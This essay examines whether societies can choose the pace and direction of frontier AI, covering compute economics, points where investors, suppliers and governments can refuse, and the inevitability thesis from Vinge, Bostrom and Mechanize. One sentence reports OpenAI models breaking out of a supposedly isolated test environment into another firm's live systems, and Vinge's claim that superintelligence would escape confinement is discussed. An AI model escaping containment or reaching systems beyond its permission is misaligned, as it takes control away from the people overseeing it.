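# Whether societies can choose the course of advanced AI, and how they may come into conflict over it

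## What is being decided, and by whom

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anyone can still choose how it develops. Some point out that the technology advances only because particular people sign contracts, switch on data centres and release products, and that each of them could decline. Others reply that competition between companies and countries has already determined its course, because if one developer refuses to build something, another will. Governments are weighing whether to slow AI down, speed it up or push it towards different uses, and a government that believes the outcome is fixed has little reason to try any of these.

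### Frontier AI and what it takes to build

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the few companies that build them. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer a medical question and shop online, whereas older programs each did a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make such a system. They start with a network of simple processing units, in which a number called a "weight" sets the strength of each connection. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when it gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. The system's knowledge comes from this process, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, rather than from programmers writing it in by hand.

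AI companies therefore need large amounts of *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and that comes from specialised chips in data centres. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and every answer to a user then takes more compute. This continuing use helps explain why OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, while the *Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving its users, who number around a billion.

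Few organisations can pay such bills. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that no state besides these two is credibly on its way to building frontier models independently. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, counts only the United States, not China. Who is right depends on how far a model can trail the leader and still count as frontier. At hacking tasks, for instance, the best model with downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is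 six or seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

At the end of 2026, AI is overtaking people in one field after another, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It also does a growing share of the work of building its successors. When AI systems help to build more capable ones, which then build the next, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*. Amodei reported that it was starting across the industry (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Many people expect it to lead to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Control over AI is already imperfect. In July, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that the company had believed was isolated and reached another firm's live systems.

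### From the first cheque to the first customer

Building a new model starts with raising money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, Woodward and Rogoyski report, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. An investor can refuse to contribute, but gives up whatever the stake would have earned. One fund's refusal changes little while others are eager to take its place, but refusal by many at once would hurt the laboratories, because they borrow far ahead of their earnings and depend on the market's continued confidence. The founders could also decline to expand, but that gets harder once they have made promises to investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was calling for slower progress while his company prepared to sell shares to the public and advertised a market worth $30 trillion.

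A few firms could cut off the whole world's supply of advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces about 90% of leading-edge chips. These figures come from a data vendor's report, WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, but Woodward and Rogoyski name the same two chokepoints. A supplier that refuses a buyer loses the sale, but governments can force their suppliers to refuse, as the United States does with China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in China's ability to catch up. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

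Most developers do not buy the chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and in 2026 Anthropic also rented from a direct competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. xAI could have refused and kept Colossus 1 to itself, but it would have given up that income.

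The chips need a building with a very large power supply, and a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs close to $40 billion. Local authorities can refuse a permit, and power companies can refuse a connection. The locality then loses the tax revenue and construction work, and the developer usually looks for a site elsewhere. Such refusals may become more common. In one American survey, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months of 2026, and the think tank IFP warns of broad bans on new data centres.

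The company's executives then decide whether to start the training run. Their researchers could refuse to carry it out, but they would give up some of the highest salaries in any industry. If the company holds off, it pays for idle chips while its rivals get ahead. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone can build AI safely, but that promise has not yet been tested.

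A company can use a finished model internally before any outsider has seen it, and this is the stage at which recursive self-improvement would happen. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks by themselves, had been doubling roughly every month. Only the company's management and staff can refuse to use a model this way, and refusing would slow their research. Customers and neighbours have no say, and regulators often lack the information to have one. The *Safety Report* finds that outsiders know especially little about how companies use their models internally.

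The most visible refusals have been decisions not to release a model. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic judged its strongest model, Mythos, too dangerous for the public and let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it. The model had reportedly found security holes in widely used software that human experts had missed for decades. By holding it back, Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general launch.

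Two months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which had gone on sale three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners at first, and that OpenAI complied.

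So a government can stop a release within hours, but it is less clear whether this one had the legal power to do so. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's reading of the law novel, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. The order covered access to two existing models and did not forbid Anthropic to train the next one.

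A developer can also refuse a customer. Anthropic has fought the US Defense Department over whether the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, which the company believes would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

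Customers make the last decision, which is whether to buy the model. A business that doesn't buy it gives up time it might have saved and risks falling behind competitors that do. Its employees have less choice, because an employer can decide for a great many people with one contract. The consultancy TCS, for example, is providing Anthropic's model Claude to 50,000 of its staff. Governments are also large customers, and Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, suggests in the university's *AI* (2025) that they use their purchasing power to demand impact assessments and rigorous testing before they buy.

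### Three things that "AI is a choice" can mean

Someone could have said no at each of these steps. Whether that makes AI a choice depends on which of three claims the speaker means.

The most modest claim is that each step is *refusable*, meaning that the actor who took it could have declined, though with some loss. A bigger claim is that there is a *collective choice*, meaning that some group (an industry, a country, all the countries with enough chips) can reach a decision together and make its members keep it. A third, separate claim is that the outcome is *steerable*, meaning that it depends, in a foreseeable way, on what people decide.

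A traffic jam shows how far these can differ. Suppose 1,000 people drive into a town every morning on a road that has room for 600. The trip takes 40 minutes in the jam, but would take 15 on an empty road. The bus, which has its own lane, takes 50. Anyone can refuse to drive and take the bus instead, but they would lose ten minutes, and the other 999 drivers would hardly notice the difference.

If each of the 1,000 drivers took the bus two mornings in five, 400 people would be on the bus and 600 on a clear road on any given day, and each driver's average trip would fall to 29 minutes. But the drivers have no way to agree on a rota or enforce one, and on a bus morning each of them could save 35 minutes by driving instead. Although they all freely chose to drive, none of them chose the jam, because they made no collective choice and no single driver's decision could determine the outcome.

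Suppose the town now has a council that can act for everyone. The council widens the road, but people who used to travel at other hours start driving at eight, and before long the jam is as bad as ever. A charge for driving at eight might have worked better. The town could make a collective choice, but it also needed a measure that would produce the outcome it wanted.

People who talk about AI often shift between these claims. When Marwala writes that the future "is written in the choices we make", his claim depends on a "we" that can act together, and the existence of many steps that could be refused does not mean there is one. Karpf says that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards. That is a claim about steering AI, and he goes on to ask who should steer it. Amodei thinks the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what developers and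 societies choose, but he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible". These views are consistent because he takes AI to be steerable in some respects and not in others.

### Pace and direction

*Pace* is how fast AI capabilities grow, and *direction* is which capabilities and uses people develop. A society could change one without the other, getting the same systems five years later or different systems just as soon. Prospect's essay *AI's biggest secret* (2025) is almost wholly about direction. Its questions are whether developers should aim at machines that match humans at everything or at tools for humans to use, and whether those tools should replace workers' tasks or give workers new ones.

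A *pause* is a temporary halt to the development of more capable systems. *Pacing*, which Amodei proposed in September 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities while development continues. Daniel Eth, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing in terms closer to a policy, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. But IFP complains that the word "pacing" is vague and could cover many different measures, so it is wise to ask anyone who favours it what exactly a company would have to stop doing.

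### The opposing claim, and why people may fight over it

The opposing view, the *inevitability thesis*, is that advanced AI will arrive in roughly the same form whatever any particular people decide. Its defenders can accept that any investor, chipmaker or company might refuse to take a step, but they argue that because the reward is so large and enough others are able to continue, somebody else will take the step soon afterwards. On this view, a refusal changes who builds the technology and perhaps when, but little else.

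Whether people believe AI can be steered affects how they judge a company that races ahead and those who try to stop it. If AI can be steered, the company is choosing to expose everyone else to the danger, and people who never agreed to that may feel entitled to stop it. If AI is inevitable, obstructing the company only hands the lead to somebody worse. Anthropic maintains that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI, and a Chinese official who reads that has reason to wonder whether an American proposal to slow down is meant to keep China behind.

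The burdens and benefits also fall on different people. A town beside a data centre may never share in the profits, and a country that builds no frontier models has to live with the decisions of those that do. In June 2026, businesses and governments allied to the United States lost access to Anthropic's two best models without warning, because of a security concern that the US government had not discussed with them. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

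## The argument that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

The inevitability thesis is older than frontier AI. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early statement of it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called the event "the Singularity" because he thought existing ways of understanding the world would stop working at that point. He accepted that it might prove technically impossible, for instance if the brain turned out to be a far more powerful computer than most researchers supposed. But he argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings such a tempting economic or military advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures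 that someone else will get them first". He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

His reasoning works well against a ban in one country. But if every country enforces the ban, the "someone else" would have to work in secret. That was easy to imagine in 1993. A frontier model now takes so many chips and so much power that building one in secret would be harder, at least until the same level of ability takes fewer chips and less power.

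In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more careful version, which he named the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectured that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with the laws of physics and the materials available.

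Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be so difficult that people never reach it, or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent worldwide refusal to build superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind, so nobody can cite the conjecture as proof that such a refusal would fail. But Bostrom does give a reason to doubt that it would last. General advances in knowledge and instruments keep making the neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

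The conjecture also gives no dates. Bostrom accepts that research funding can affect which capabilities come first, and that people may never use a capability they obtain. He even considers the conjecture compatible with a history in which the Industrial Revolution never happened and inventions came slowly.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much bolder version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that people will end up with much the same technologies, developed "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which a barrier can delay but not keep from reaching the bottom. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that people can forgo it entirely.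 For AI, they think the eventual outcome is full automation, because a person with better tools can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

Between them, these texts supply the following argument:

1. Nature fixes the order in which inventions become possible.
2. Once an invention is possible, several people soon arrive at it independently.
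3. If a technology gives its adopters a large and quick economic or military advantage, attempts to forgo it fail.
4. AI gives such an advantage, and AI that replaces workers gives a larger one than AI that assists them.
5. Therefore people will build advanced AI, including AI that can do every job, whatever any of them decides.

### Inventions that several people made at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. They added that nobody can know it in advance. Two years later the psychologist Floyd Allport, analysing Ogburn's theory in *Social Change*, restated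 the idea as the claim that a genius's achievement is "the inevitable product of the thought of the age".

Barnett and colleagues rely on cases in which different people invented the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office with designs for almost the same telephone. The technology writer Brian Potter, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), also considers such cases common, and adds that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880.

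Kelly (2010), a founder of the magazine *Wired*, reasons that if inventions were bound to happen, inventors should be more or less interchangeable. He reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found that they were when he worked through Ogburn and Thomas's list. Few inventors do seem to have been indispensable. If Bell had given up in January 1876, people would still have had telephones, and Gray would be known as the inventor. Similarly, if one AI company stops or a brilliant researcher resigns, that probably won't prevent advanced AI from being built.

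But the economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, because the people who compiled them never surveyed inventions as a whole. Finding 148 important inventions with several inventors would reveal an impressive pattern if there were 200 important inventions in total, but would be only a curiosity if there were 20,000.

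The list also includes only things that people invented, so it would leave out any invention that everyone capable of making it had chosen not to make, or that a law had prevented.

A second inventor also doesn't make an invention inevitable if something stops both of them. Bell and Gray applied to the same patent office under the same laws, so one act of Congress could have held up both telephones. Whittle and von Ohain were working in Britain and Nazi Germany, which would soon be at war, so holding up both jet engines would have taken an agreement between the two countries. The coincidence of dates shows that both inventions were ready to be made, but not how hard they would have been to delay or reshape, which depended on who would have had to agree.

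Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who regarded independent multiple discovery as the normal pattern in science, but they leave out a condition he attached. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. If few people are looking, an invention can take a long time to appear. Potter mentions in (Roughly) Daily that the science and technology needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

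The wait has been much shorter with AI. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That fits Merton's account, since many well-funded people were looking by then. Investors and governments can redirect attention, at least in principle. But hundreds of billions of dollars now go into AI every year, so no one can count on people overlooking the next step.

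### Whether there is only one path

Some inventions have to come before others. People cannot build a telescope before they can grind lenses. But when neither of two inventions depends on the other, either could come first. Luke Drago, co-founder of a company that wants to build AI loyal to individual users, uses this point against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism* (2025). He sees no reason why tools for attacking computer systems should have to come before tools for defending them.

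Barnett and colleagues look for a stricter pattern of development in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farmland, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a society's problems.

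Drago replies with the example of Mesoamerica, whose peoples put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya laid paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. Whichever explanation is right, these societies had the capability and left it largely unused, which Bostrom's conjecture allows but is hard to reconcile with the Mechanize essay. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects such divergences from the premodern world, concludes that there are more workable paths than people tend to assume, though not an unlimited number.

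A defender of this argument can always say that carts did come to Mexico in the end. Drago rightly calls this unfalsifiable, because any technology that is missing today might still arrive later. A prediction without a date may be true, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should do this decade.

### How competition could remove the choice

The argument's third premise is that restraint fails when a technology offers a large advantage, so people who can build advanced AI will build it. Barnett and colleagues support this premise with the examples of nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them, and of failed attempts to control the printing press and strong encryption. They accept human cloning as a real exception but consider it weak evidence so far, because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country any meaningful advantage.

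Drago notices that the claim has narrowed from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He also suspects that Mechanize decides which advantages were decisive by looking at what people went on to build. This is a fair worry, but researchers could address it by estimating each technology's advantage from what people believed before the outcome was known. They could then check whether restraint failed more often when the expected advantage was large.

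The premise also needs a mechanism, and the best-known one comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2015 he argued that "technological determinism", a term scholars mostly use as an insult, is a family of claims, some of them valuable. These claims put more weight than usual on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society. Someone can accept one tendency without the other. They might think that inventions follow their own course but societies decide freely how to use them, or that people choose a technology freely but then have to live with it. Britain's Parliament, for example, settled a dispute between rival railway gauges in 1846, and once the tracks were laid, changing them was very expensive.

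The claims also vary in strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has the greater effect. Mechanize's essay is close to the strong form, although it gives economic incentives a large role.

Dafoe calls the mechanism *military-economic adaptationism*. Countries adopt different technologies, organise themselves around them in different ways, and compete in war and trade. A country that declines a useful technology tends to lose territory, income or influence to those that adopt it, unless it adopts the technology too. Eventually, all the remaining countries use it. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and even if most people dislike it.

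Dafoe treats this as a special case of *sociotechnical selectionism*, in which some process favours certain combinations of technology and society over others. Military and market competition narrows the range of viable societies, whereas the results of selection by voters, religious authorities or professional bodies depend more on what those people value, as opponents of determinism have long argued. The third premise should therefore be truest where competition is fiercest, and a government that wanted more choice would have to reduce that competition.

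### Ten years or a thousand

Dafoe's most important condition is scale. Determinism tends to look right for whole civilisations over long periods, but wrong for one company or town over a few years. According to *Dilemmas of Determinism*, philosophers of technology used to write about technology as a powerful force in history while historians attacked the idea, partly because the two groups worked at very different scales. Bostrom similarly points out that it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, yet easy to predict that she will have arrived after five.

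Other critics of the Mechanize essay object that one person can change the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A different officer might have started a nuclear war. This shows that not every small deviation fades like a ripple in Mechanize's stream. The effects of losing one telephone inventor would have faded quickly because another was standing by, but the effects of a nuclear war would have lasted. The case doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the invention of nuclear missiles, since they already existed.

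For most decisions about AI, the relevant period is the next ten years or so. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by eight years might seem minor to a historian in the year 3000, but the delay would cover most of the period a government in 2026 can plan for. It could also determine how much researchers know about controlling such a system before one exists. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, so even if they are right that advanced AI will eventually be built, they have not shown that the next ten years are settled.

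But AI may shorten the long run. Vinge thought that once greater-than-human intelligence drove research, developments expected to take a million years could come within a century. If recursive self-improvement has even a small part of that effect, ten years could bring as much technical change as earlier centuries did, and the outcome that determinists expect in the distant future might arrive within a government's planning period.

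The competition that Dafoe describes may not speed up to match. It still depends on countries losing wars or markets, or watching others lose them, and that usually takes years. So over a single decade, much of the pressure comes from what governments and companies expect competition to do to them later. These expectations can be wrong, and people can revise them when they learn something new about their rivals or the technology.

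### How good the advantage is

The fourth premise seems plausible. A machine that can do any task would be useful in every industry and army, and Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that rejects it to fall far behind quickly. Governments already act as if they agree. The United States restricts China's access to chips, which it probably would not do if it thought AI offered only a minor benefit.

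Vinge's case for inevitability depends on each advance rewarding whoever makes it, but his case for alarm implies that the final advance won't. He denied that a machine far more intelligent than people would be anyone's tool, and he thought it would escape any attempt to confine it. If he is right, the country that builds it first will have something it cannot control, rather than a weapon or a workforce, and may be among the first to suffer.

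A company may have reason to keep building more advanced models even while it believes that some later model would ruin it. This can happen if every model before the ruinous one brings real gains and nobody knows which model that will be. If researchers could say roughly where the danger begins, and rivals agreed, each would have a selfish reason to stop before that point. The premise that companies gain by continuing would then no longer apply beyond it.

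The part about full automation is a further claim. A country could gain an overwhelming advantage from AI and still use it mainly to assist workers, if doing so turned out to be competitive or if its rivals were under the same rules.

### Determinism and fatalism

*Determinism*, in the general philosophical sense, is the view that earlier causes, including people's decisions, settle what happens. *Fatalism* is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever people decide. A sick man is a fatalist if he says there is no point in calling a doctor because it's already settled whether he'll recover. A determinist would reply that if he recovers, it may well be because he called a doctor.

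Vinge thinks people cannot prevent the Singularity but may still influence how it starts, and so how much harm it does. He attributes it to "humans' natural competitiveness" and to what technology makes possible, but adds that "we are the initiators". He compares it to an avalanche, which small things set off, and admits that it may not be clear which nudge would help.

Barnett and colleagues sound more like fatalists when they say that the outcome doesn't depend on present choices, but their reasons don't support that claim. Economic incentives work only through the people who respond to them. At most, the incentives show that *replacing* a few of these people would make little difference, because their successors would respond in the same way. They don't show what would happen if nearly all of these people acted differently at once. Barnett and colleagues essentially forecast that this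 won't happen.

The argument may be a good forecast, as Vinge's was in many respects, and the period his forecast covers still has four years left. But a predictable event can still be avoidable. Anyone can predict tomorrow's traffic jam, yet the drivers could prevent it if they had a way to agree. The historian Alex Roland, whose argument Jedlička reports, describes technology as opening a door that people then choose whether to walk through. They have usually made an earlier choice too, when they invented the technology.

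Drago confuses determinism with fatalism in one of his objections. He notes that Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history yet wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and argues that people who believe their cause is inevitable needn't work for it. But a determinist can believe that the revolution will come because people like Marx will write pamphlets. The founders of Mechanize can likewise believe that full automation is coming and want it to come sooner, and they openly say they do.

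Drago's argument about responsibility is stronger. He coined the word "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already settled who is saved and who is damned, and his main objection is that the belief excuses people from responsibility for what they do. He quotes an estimate that Barnett, one of the founders, published earlier in 2025, of about a one in three chance that human wages will crash below subsistence level within 20 years. Someone who believes the risk is that high and works to speed up automation can't plead that his work makes no difference, because the essay itself presents hastening automation as a real option. Barnett and his co-founders have another defence, which is that they think the benefits, such as cures that greatly lengthen lives, will far outweigh the harms. They may be right, but that is an argument that automation is good, and it would need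 to succeed whether or not automation is inevitable.

### Whether believing it makes it true

Some sociologists suspect that the inevitability thesis helps bring about what it predicts. Jedlička explains the idea with Merton's example of a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Customers of a sound bank come to believe it will fail, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their money.

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable could help bring it about in several ways. An investor who thinks superintelligence is certain puts in more money. A researcher who thinks someone will build it anyway decides it might as well be her and takes the job. A government that thinks its rival can't be stopped doesn't propose a treaty, and the rival takes that into account in its own decisions. Drago thinks the Mechanize essay, which ends with an invitation to apply for a job, is meant solely to recruit, because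 few people can advance frontier AI and the company needs some of them.

Unlike the bank's customers, who had no reason to withdraw their money except the belief that others would, companies and governments have other reasons to want AI, and those would remain if everyone stopped calling it inevitable. So the belief surely affects the pace of development, through money and talent, but it could account for the whole outcome only if the advantage of AI were mostly imaginary. The prophecy could also be self-defeating. Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI will provoke organised resistance, perhaps enough to redirect development.

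Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs of this belief among legislators. Leach sorted passages of testimony by theme, using 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. Industry witnesses often said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American interests and values. Senators took up all three ideas.

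Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that this belief in inevitability persuaded senators that laws to slow AI down were not worth considering.

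The quotations are real, but the study doesn't show how common the view was or where the senators got it. Leach gives representative examples without counting them, and deliberately concentrated on ideas that fit the industry's account of the public interest or older beliefs about progress. The paper also gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, but its own list has 21 witnesses, of whom eight came purely from the technology industry and five more had a partial or former connection to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never stated the belief outright, so Leach had to infer it.

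Still, Blumenthal's remark shows how this kind of prediction might be self-fulfilling. He was predicting what legislators would do, and he was a legislator with more influence over the matter than most. If enough of his colleagues reason the same way, there will be no pause, and their prediction will have come true. Dotson (2015) connects the belief that some technologies are unavoidable with antidemocratic habits of mind, which makes sense because people who think a decision has already been made see no reason to vote on it.

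Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because witnesses described AI as inevitable and yet so fragile that strict laws might stifle it. But a witness could consistently believe that the world will get advanced AI whatever Congress does, and that Congress can still determine whether American companies build it. Dally's concern about "preserving the U.S. lead" fits this position. The position still implies that American law has considerable influence, since it can change who builds AI and perhaps when.

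*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Barkett finds that each writer says he is not a prophet but then prophesies, places AI's arrival in a story of historical and moral progress, admits risks but remains optimistic, and lets the reader conclude that companies like his are indispensable. Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the resemblance must come at least partly from the position their companies share.

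The similarity might also come from the evidence, since two well-informed people who had watched AI improve for years could easily reach the same conclusion and write similar things about it. Barkett says his method cannot show whether readers are persuaded, and he does not address whether the predictions are accurate. Amodei has since proposed slowing AI down while still calling a halt infeasible, so a leader in that position can believe both that AI is coming and that people can choose its pace.

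An analysis of rhetoric can show who benefits from a claim and how they make it sound natural, but claims that benefit the people making them are often true. Mechanize would gain if everyone believed that automation was inevitable, and Drago's company, which is building an alternative, would gain if they didn't. Finding out which of them is right requires looking at what people did about past technologies that offered a large advantage.

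## Technologies that societies have refused, delayed or abandoned

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, argues that people hold back technologies all the time. To explain why people who feared AI so rarely proposed slowing it down, Grace argues that many of them assumed holding back a technology would be radical and unheard of. She lists about ten technologies that she guesses were valuable and that worries about safety or ethics slowed drastically. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that countries with very different cultures often settle on similar limits without a treaty. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, for example, even though she thinks it would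 make a country more competitive.

Some of Grace's evidence is weaker. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace takes this as a sign that economic incentives are less powerful than people think. But the delay, like the maser's, came from a lack of effort rather than a refusal.

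### How AI Impacts chose its cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studied such cases one at a time. It counted a technology as resisted if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from it but held back because of ethical objections or harms to other people. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then investigated promising ones to find out how much value people had given up and why. As of October 2023, the project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, included three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and the deliberate infection of volunteers to test vaccines. It also included eleven plausible cases not yet investigated, among them ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons and the genetic engineering of humans.

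This definition leaves out people who decline a technology because it would harm them personally. Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, since almost nobody would gain by eating it. Refusing to build superintelligence would be about as easy if its builders would be among its first victims, as Vinge thought, and if they knew it. The project looks at the harder situation, in which the builder gains and others bear the risk. Not every case fits, since Italians who voted against nuclear power were probably afraid for themselves as well.

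Geoengineering is a better example. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the worldwide benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A large country acting alone would gain at least tens of billions. The idea dates from 1974, but climate scientists treated it as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with that. The number of papers on it then grew more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

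Even so, no large country had deployed the technology when AI Impacts looked into it. Most climate scientists and some environmental groups opposed the experiments needed to show that it was safe, and governments held back without that evidence. Most of the benefit lies decades ahead, though, so no government has yet given up anything like a trillion dollars.

The vaccine case concerns *human challenge trials*, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but the first covid challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. In its list, AI Impacts estimates that 100,000 to a million lives were lost to the delay, but its later summary mentions only "many thousands", so the estimate is very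 rough.

AI Impacts traces this caution to the ethics boards that have had to approve American medical research since 1974. People blame a board when a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but rarely when patients die because it blocked a good one. The restraint was never total, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. It is also unclear how much the drug companies wanted to run such trials, since Pfizer would have sold its vaccine anyway and may have gained little by selling it two months earlier.

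### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species. Some worried that they might turn a harmless microbe into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

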